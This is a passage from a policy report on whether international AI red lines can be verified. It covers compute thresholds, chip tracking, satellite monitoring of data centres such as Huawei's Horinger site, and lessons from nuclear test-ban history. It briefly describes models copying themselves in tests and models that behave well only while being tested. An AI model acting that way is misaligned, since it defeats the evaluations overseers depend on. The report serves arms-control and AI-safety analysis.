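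The self-replication red line would revive the dispute over defensive research. Developers and government institutes test whether models can copy themselves because they need to know how close the danger is. A state could build self-spreading AI and call the programme safety testing, much as a germ weapons laboratory can call its work vaccine research. A treaty would need to specify which tests are allowed and who must be told about them.

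A ban on self-improvement or superintelligence resembles the convention least, because no leading AI power has given up that work. The United States could survive 14 years of undetected Soviet cheating because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a follower needs at most a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so a defector who exposed the cheating after 14 years would be far too late.

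## Which AI limits could be verified with present methods

Most plans for checking an AI treaty start with the size of training runs. A very large run needs thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, so it leaves physical traces. None of the campaign's examples is a limit on training, but MIRI's draft treaty uses such a limit to enforce its ban on superintelligence.

Checking such a limit requires governments to declare their chips and data centres, inspectors to count them and confirm what the chips did, and other countries to look for undeclared sites.

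### How large a forbidden run would be

An Nvidia H100, an older chip that researchers still use as a reference, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. That is about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the three American state laws, in that time takes about 32,000 H100s. Each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site draws about 45 megawatts.

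Newer chips change these numbers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s each and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76:

| Chip | Operations in 90 days | Chips for a 10²⁶ run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Nvidia B200 | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 13,000 | 25 MW |
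| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 42,000 | 75 MW |

The power estimate for the B200 assumes 14 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, plus 10% for cooling. The Huawei estimate adds the same 10% to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a figure implied by *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's profile of one Chinese site. Better American chips have almost halved the electricity a run needs. A Chinese run on Huawei's less efficient chips would use more and be easier to notice. A government willing to wait could also use fewer chips. With 10,000 H100s, the same run would take about 290 days.

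### Declaring and counting the chips

An inspector can compare a government's declaration with supply records, because very few companies can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest. Even a million H100s could complete 31 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

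The records are weaker for Chinese chips. Cottier and Bye can only estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Confirming a Chinese declaration would require access to the business records of Huawei and its suppliers.

Counting AI chips is the verification step closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an overview from MIRI, concludes that inspectors could start immediately if governments let them into data centres. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

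Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres away. But a government that extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place, and according to the overview, chips probably need better protection against tampering first. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing American export controls. The American government may therefore fund this technology whether or not it wants a treaty.

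### Confirming what the declared chips did

A data centre that trains a forbidden model can look just like one that answers customers' questions. The MIRI overview therefore proposes "compute accounting", in which the operator records every job, lets inspectors check the records, and shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

If a country declared a million H100s, they would provide 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 3.2 percent of that total. If the country could combine spare capacity at many sites, inspectors would have to account for almost 97 percent of the chip-hours to rule out such a run.

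Random sampling makes this easier. If the country hid the run by falsifying 3.2 percent of its records, an inspector who re-ran 100 randomly chosen jobs of equal size would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false record. This only works if the operator cannot change the records after learning which ones the inspector picked, and if re-running a job reliably exposes a false record.

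*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft intended for rival states, proposes a system meant to meet both conditions. Devices on the network cables would commit the operator to a record of the traffic, but the operator would keep the data. The inspector would later choose random pieces of the traffic, and the operator would have to feed them into a secure computer that repeats the work and reveals only an answer in an agreed format. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording part, which provides raw evidence of how chips were used. It does not cover the search for undeclared chips.

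Re-running a job to check it is difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so even a faithful repeat rarely matches exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts small numerical differences when it repeats sampled blocks of fine-tuning. Secure hardware is also slow, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) finds that checks inside it must be infrequent to keep training efficient.

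Most re-runs could be avoided if the operator supplied a cryptographic proof that it did the declared work, or if the chip signed a report of what it ran (attestation). *OVIG* (2026) says that proofs still require too much computation for routine large-model training and that attestation is important but incomplete. Much of this work addresses the case of a customer who distrusts a hired AI company, but a government with its own chip engineers would be much more capable of cheating.

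The MIRI overview also favours a cruder method that doesn't require inspecting code. Inspectors would divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the data connections between the groups. Each group could still run models to answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology.

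Inspectors could also confirm that the chips are off. In the December 2026 survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) writes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. More precise tools would let the data centres turn back on. Present methods can therefore support a sweeping ban better than a narrow one. But a state gives up far more under a sweeping ban, so V rises in the rule of thumb for signing, which could easily cancel the benefit of better checks.

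### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the weakest point of any agreement, and they note that most proposals concentrate on declared facilities. Inspectors would have to find the hidden chips, while the other verification steps concern chips they already know about.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one researcher's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Smaller sites use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, and about 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. How well satellites work therefore depends on the limit that negotiators choose:

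| Limit | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | Unusually large cooling plant |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Cooling like that of ordinary commercial buildings |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | The equivalent of three or four containers |

The bottom row shows the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. As training methods improve, regulators would have to adopt limits from lower rows of the table to keep covering the same abilities.

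These figures also apply only if nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they expect the upper end to be difficult to hide. A 10²⁶ run needs 32,000, which is within that range. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be considerably better at detecting sites.

Electricity records are of limited use for identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power all day. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ 15-fold. They counted more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. A 45-megawatt site would be about 0.2 percent of that total.

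People inside a project may report activity that satellites miss. The MIRI overview says that interviews and whistleblower programmes would probably be effective and can test almost any claim, including those about how a company trains its models. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, also lists whistleblower protection among the main mechanisms and says that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks. But smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk, and a promise of protection offers little security where the government controls the courts. The Soviet germ weapons programme was huge, yet Vladimir Pasechnik did not expose it until 1989.

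### What outsiders could see at Horinger

Analysts can learn a lot about a data centre without entering it. Epoch AI, a research group, bought satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated each building's power from the type, size and number of its cooling units. The buildings in the northern zone look almost the same as the others but have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably do not house powerful AI chips.

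The images also showed which buildings were operating. Moving fan blades left coloured "ghosts" in some pictures, and in March 2026 water vapour was visible above some cooling towers. By August three AI buildings were operating, and Epoch AI expected a fourth to open in December.

The researchers could not see the chips, so they inferred which chip models were installed from Huawei's sales and assumed four months between sale and installation. They estimated computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

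At the central estimate, the site could complete a 10²⁶ run in about 36 days, compared with 80 days at the low estimate and about 21 at the high one. That range is too wide to give a useful chip count, but even at the low estimate Horinger could break a 10²⁶ limit within three months.

The images do not show what the chips compute, so inspectors can use this kind of monitoring only to decide where to look. Epoch AI also used Huawei's documents and a local government announcement, which a state with something to hide would not publish. Even in the United States, where builders must file permits, the 13 large sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide.

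### What the main studies call ready

The broadest assessment comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, deliberately make the problem hard. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that less and less compute will buy the same ability, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. These are their verdicts:

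| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips, or knowledge of risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

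Harack and colleagues write that governments could verify many AI agreements today, but these are mostly agreements about cooperation rather than red lines. They rate the regulation of data centres, the category closest to a limit on training, as unverifiable for now.

One proposal for verifying limits that present methods cannot verify is to use specialised hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust to process secret data. The MIRI overview considers such trusted infrastructure "a tall order". It estimates that engineers could design and test one tamper-proof add-on for existing chips in under two years, but says most of the methods it covers need years of research first.

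The two reports agree on most points, though they are not fully independent, since Aaron Scher of MIRI worked on both. MIRI says inspections to establish where the chips are could start immediately. This does not contradict Harack and colleagues' "no" on what is possible now, which concerns what the chips are doing.

Opinion was still divided in 2026 on whether present methods could verify limits on AI. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has American and Chinese contributors, is more cautious. It says that the methods vary in maturity and calls for more testing with public authorities and industry before anyone can identify arrangements that both countries would accept.

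### The pilots of 2026

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a paper by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two small verification pilots already under way. Amodo is building a re-computation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which makes its results more useful than a company's own demonstration.

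These companies have an interest in the field's success, and the pilots are tiny compared with a large training run. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s would fill about 1,000 racks if each rack holds four servers of eight chips. The research community is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

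In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, verification researcher nacicankaya writes that governments currently seem to favour faster AI development and that the possibility of verification alone is unlikely to change their minds. The researcher still wants verification work done early, in case leaders come to see AI as an extreme risk and have little time to act.

### Bans on what a model can do

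To verify a red line on AI behaviour, inspectors need a good test for that behaviour, proof that the tested model is the one in use, and a way to find every other model that might break the rule. Counting chips helps only with finding other models.

Tests measure a model's abilities more easily than its tendencies. An inspector can tell a model to break into a computer and start a copy of itself there, as the Palisade researchers did, and record how often it succeeds. But if a model would try to copy itself once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of revealing it. Inspectors would need about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance. A model that recognises tests could also behave well only while being tested.

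Confirming which model a company runs is closer to being solved. Some Nvidia chips can already run code that both sides have approved without revealing secrets to either. The MIRI overview warns that existing chips may not withstand a determined government, and that researchers still cannot reliably measure many important properties of AI systems. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University proposes a similar combination of rigorous tests before release and, afterward, tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

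All of this applies only to models that inspectors know about. Outsiders, including rival governments, can test a model that a company sells or publishes, but not one that a military laboratory keeps to itself.

### Bans on what people do with AI

Red lines on use include the easiest AI limit to check and some of the hardest. The easiest is a ban on chatbots posing as humans, because anyone with an internet connection can ask a public chatbot whether it is human. A ban on software that launches missiles without a human decision is among the hardest. That software might run on one ordinary computer, with no unusual chips or power supply, inside a country's most secret system. A government could let foreign officers watch a launch exercise and then change the software the next day.

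Limits on autonomous weapons are almost as difficult to verify. Harack and colleagues call these weapons the main exception to their optimism about verification, because they are mobile, the technical methods for checking them are weak, and armed forces are unwilling to reveal how their weapons work.

The table below assumes the inspected government admits inspectors to its declared data centres but not to its military systems. The verdicts are rough judgements.

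| Limit | What inspectors could examine | Is it true in 2026 that nobody can check? |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed impersonation | Public services | No |
| Uncontrolled release of cyber agents | Published models | Mostly not, since an open release is visible |
| Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips, buildings, power and records | Partly: large sites are visible, but inspectors could confirm their work only crudely |
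| Systems that cannot be shut down | A shutdown drill, with power meters | Partly: a drill works only at declared sites |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Models on sale or published | Partly: secret models are out of reach |
| Self-replication | Models on sale or published | Partly, for the same reason |
| Mass surveillance | Cameras, purchases and testimony | Partly: the software is hidden |
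| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | A few hundred chips | Mostly, if a state hides them |
| Self-improvement | Research records and experiments | Mostly |
| Superintelligence | Computing power, as a stand-in | Mostly, unless states shut down large data centres |
| Autonomous weapons | Software inside weapons | Mostly |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Secret launch systems | Yes |

Ranking the limits by how easily they can be verified gives quite a different order from ranking them by how easily they can be defined. A ban on AI control of nuclear launch is the hardest to verify, though it is among the easiest to define. Only a ban on undisclosed impersonation ranks high on both, so a government that accepted only limits it could define and verify could have started with that one in 2026.

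## How governments decide whether verification is good enough

Experts can estimate how likely a monitoring system is to catch a violation, but governments decide what likelihood is acceptable. The minimum they will accept is called adequate verification, which means checks good enough to catch a significant violation in time to respond. The nuclear test ban is the best case for studying that decision, because seismologists improved their methods for more than 60 years while governments kept disputing the standard.

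### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground test may be detectable only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake makes rock slip along a fault, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Background noise could hide this difference in a weak signal, so seismologists could detect many small events in the Soviet Union without being able to identify them.

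Inspectors could settle a doubtful case by visiting the site and drilling for radioactive debris. By early 1963, Daley writes, Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 events a year remained unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random. These would be their chances of finding at least one secret test:

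| Secret tests among the 70 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 37% | 68% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but arithmetic cannot establish whether 68 percent is enough or 37 percent is too little. Daley calls both governments' numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

The Soviet Union argued that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. A top secret American paper from 1963, cited in an appendix by Coe and Vaynman, concluded that the Soviets worried mainly about inspectors finding targets for a strike on their nuclear forces, and that they also objected to any authority on Soviet soil that they did not control. In 1959 they had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they had no such secrets to protect.

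American critics of a ban also worried that a country could muffle its tests by conducting them in large cavities. Physicists worked out this method, known as decoupling, in 1959. The United States tested it in Mississippi in 1966 with a 380-ton explosion in a cavity about 34 metres wide, which an earlier nuclear test had left in a salt formation. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt.

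Cheating this way would be hard, however. In the same proportions, a 5-kiloton test would need a cavity about 80 metres wide. The cheating country would have to remove some 270,000 cubic metres of salt without anyone noticing and then keep radioactive gas from leaking out.

In August 1963 the three governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Weak verification helps explain this exception, but so does the wish to keep testing. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The treaty alone cannot show which reason mattered more, because either would have led to it.

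### Better monitoring without ratification

In 1976 a disarmament committee in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. Its task was to work out what a global seismic network could detect, and it left governments to judge whether that was good enough for a treaty. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

Their work became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network is designed to have 337 facilities, including 170 seismic stations and others that detect sound waves or sample the air for radioactive material. Once the treaty is in force, a party can request an on-site inspection, which 30 of the executive council's 51 members must approve.

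On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed 67 in favour. Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, writes that people considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, a concern that better seismometers could address. They also argued that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing warheads, and better seismometers could not resolve that objection.

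Monitoring has improved since 1999. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which yielded less than a kiloton. The Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, argues that these advances should leave few questions about whether verification is effective. A sceptic writing for the New Paradigms Forum replies that there are still "real reasons for concern". He accepts that computer models have greatly improved the care of old warheads, but asks whether confidence in them can last indefinitely without testing.

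The treaty is still not in force because all 44 countries on a fixed list must ratify it first. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* counted 35 ratifications in March 2008. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brought the total back to 35. The reasons Russia and India have given for their positions are unrelated to detecting tests. Russia said it was matching the American position, and India, which has never signed, has long objected that the treaty does not commit the nuclear powers to disarm.

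The dispute over small tests also continues. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Proceedings from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, described the debate that followed as "white hot" and noted confusion about what "zero yield" meant. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and American officials interpret the ban as covering any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. In February 2026 they accused China of conducting a small test in June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China denied this. The organisation that runs the network said it had recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test but could not establish their cause.

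This history is strong evidence that better monitoring is not enough to get a treaty ratified, but weaker evidence that concerns about monitoring were only ever a pretext. No network can detect the smallest explosions the treaty bans. A senator who insisted on catching every one of them had a real technical objection in 1999 and would still have it today, although no test ban could meet that standard.

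### Who sets the standard

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, has made the fullest case that such standards are political. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), she studied the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that common American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered agreement. As Daley summarises her account, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions. Instruments have detection limits and measurable false alarm rates, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

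According to her curriculum vitae, Gallagher was executive director of the American government's task force on the treaty in 2000 and 2001, so she was not a neutral observer. But people who disagree about the treaty can accept her main point. Under a widely used American standard, as Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes it, verification is good enough if the United States would discover "militarily significant violations" in time to respond. Seismologists can say whether they would detect a 1-kiloton test, but whether the test would matter depends on who carries it out. A country building its first bomb could learn a great deal from it, while Russia could learn very little.

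Both sides of the debate have exaggerated the technical facts. In *Verification*, his 1985 study for SIPRI, Allan Krass mocks enthusiasts who claimed that satellites could read car licence plates, and alarmists who invented bizarre ways to evade detection. Van der Vink and Paine went further and accused test-ban opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring. In their abstract, they call this a misuse of technical arguments to keep nuclear testing going.

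"Impossible to verify" can therefore mean technically or politically infeasible. Verifying a limit is technically infeasible if no known method could meet a reasonable standard even with full access. It is politically infeasible if a suitable method exists but a government refuses the access it requires, or if a government insists on a standard that no method could meet. In 1963, enough visits would have let inspectors investigate far more of the suspicious events, so the disagreement over the number of visits was mostly political. Detecting a fully muffled test of a few tons was and still is mostly a technical problem.

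The record since the Cold War also points to politics. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although satellites and sensors kept improving. Gallagher (2011), in *International Security on the Road to Nuclear Zero*, writes that governments accepted much stronger compliance mechanisms after the Cold War, but that some of the strongest supporters of these mechanisms then decided they were no longer worth the trouble. She calls the change under President George W. Bush the most dramatic.

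George Perkovich and James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2010), consider verification less important than security politics and enforcement. They point out that even with perfect verification, governments would still have to find a way to stop a state that had decided to break the rules.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman give a different explanation for refusals that look political, the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections can also expose secrets that a rival could use in a war or an arms race, so a government may refuse them even if it intends to comply.

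In one model of arms control, a state could arm secretly and another state tries to detect it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive, which sets a minimum chance of detection. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement, which sets a maximum for that chance. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible.

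Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition for the minimum is:

[p + d(1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, d is the chance of detecting the attempt if it fails, and k is the cost of the round. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, and R is the largest reward the other state can offer for complying. The cheater loses the reward if monitors catch it before its arming succeeds, or if the arming succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons.

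Suppose R is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If p is 0.1, the condition becomes 1 + 9d ≥ 4, so monitors need a detection chance of at least 33 percent. If p is 0.2, they need 88 percent. Suppose also that any monitoring above 60 percent would expose too many secrets. The slower form of arming (p = 0.1) then leaves a workable range of 33 to 60 percent, but the faster form (p = 0.2) leaves none. AI could therefore make an agreement impossible, even with the same inspectors, if it let a country gain a large advantage quickly.

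Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of cases, which they say account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Inspectors needed access to presidential palaces and to the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.
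- **The great powers between the world wars.** They limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces, partly because they would have revealed how weak it was.
- **The superpowers in the Cold War.** A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for medium-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept them itself.

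The missile case is the most useful for AI because the negotiators found a technical solution. American officials devised a sensor for a Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles. It could show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

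This theory fits the test ban well in 1963, when Moscow feared spying. It fits less well in 1999, because a distant seismic station reveals little about an army and American negotiators had already accepted the treaty's inspection rules. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe, but the Senate's defence of future testing does not fit that claim. Their model also assumes that both states would gain from an agreement if monitoring were safe and reliable, so it leaves out any state for which V is greater than B in the rule of thumb for signing.

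### Telling military use from civilian use

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring they need. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might discover.

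| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Intrusive inspections are needed but tolerable, as with nuclear material |
| **Many uses** | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections, as with warships | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods. They rated the evidence as strong support for their theory in 23 periods, moderate in one and neutral in five. Five periods fell in the dead zone, and they produced one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

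A technology can also move between categories. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the 1970s the missiles stood in silos and were easy to tell apart. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon.

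The 23 strong ratings deserve some caution because Vaynman and Volpe chose the categories and judged the fit themselves. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although their table records no attempt to negotiate limits on them and few governments would have wanted to ban lorries even if they could have verified a ban.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but its parts differ enough to consider separately. These placements are rough judgements:

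| What inspectors would examine | Can they tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | They can see the building, but hardly what the chips are doing | Very widely | Dead zone, unless the limit covers all use |
| General-purpose models | Hardly, since the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes | Very widely | Dead zone |
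| Weapons software | Hardly, since an update can change what a weapon does | Across many weapons | Dead zone |

The exception for data centres matters because a limit on training compute can be enforced without separating military from civilian work. If every run above the limit is forbidden, inspectors only have to establish how large a run is. Coe and Vaynman suggest, in hindsight, that the great powers between the world wars could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian or military. Nobody would have had to tell the two apart, but every country would have lost the vehicles' economic value. A general limit on AI training would likewise give up the economic value of the runs it forbids.

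The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argued in a July paper that comparing AI with weapons is a mistake. The institute says that AI is a general-purpose capability, so methods designed for counting and capping weapons do not suit it, and that countries are really competing over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. This is a fair objection to a treaty on "military AI", but a weaker one to a limit on training runs, because inspectors can count chips.

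The two variables also leave out how valuable a single secret can be. No government lets a rival examine its nuclear launch system. The theory would predict tolerable inspections, as with nuclear material, because launch software has only one use, but international nuclear inspectors mostly visit civilian plants. For a ban on AI control of nuclear launch, the sensitivity of the launch system matters far more than how widely anyone uses the software.

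Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use dead-zone technologies rather than whether they possess them. That would favour red lines on use, but they acknowledge that other states could respond only after the damage was done. A late response might be tolerable for undisclosed impersonation, but hardly for a nuclear launch.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley accepts that better technology could help solve these problems by letting inspectors learn more while intruding less, but he calls this "only half of the ledger". His example is an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

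Even summary reports from a data centre could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, hiring records and power use, or store them until better AI could extract more from them. The inspected government would therefore restrict the data. With less data, the rival would be less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement would demand a higher standard of verification, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

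The rule of thumb for signing can show how a better monitor might prevent an agreement. Take the state from the earlier examples, with B at 10, V at 4, L at 20 and q at 0.5:

| Monitoring | Chance of detection (d) | Cost of inspection (S) | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | 0.6 | 1 | +1 | Signs |
| Better analysis, which also reveals more secrets | 0.8 | 5 | −1 | Refuses |
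| Better analysis with the secrets filtered out | 0.8 | 2 | +2 | Signs |

The last row represents Daley's remedy, which he calls "filterability". The monitoring system would separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers would test how much information leaked when inspectors asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data. Daley also wants the parties to agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, and to have a panel they all trust judge the sensitive results. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement was close.

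People who work on privacy-preserving verification are more hopeful. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a computer prove that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a data centre could prove that no training run had exceeded the limit while keeping its models and data secret. If an honest operator always answers "no violation", a rival who hears that every day learns nothing more. Much of the leakage Daley describes comes from reports with more detail, such as how busy the chips were, so negotiators could reduce it by asking narrower questions.

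But a narrow answer is useful only if the other side trusts the equipment that produced it and believes the answer covers every relevant chip. Checking either may require the kind of access that the proof was meant to avoid. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he says that whether filterability would work against a hostile state is "conjecture". He does not expect filterability to remove the problem completely, because no protocol can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

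The missile sensor of the 1980s is a good precedent for the hopeful view because it helped complete a treaty without revealing secrets. But by the last stages of those talks, the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed which missiles to give up and were still held up by verification. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit that a similar device could check.
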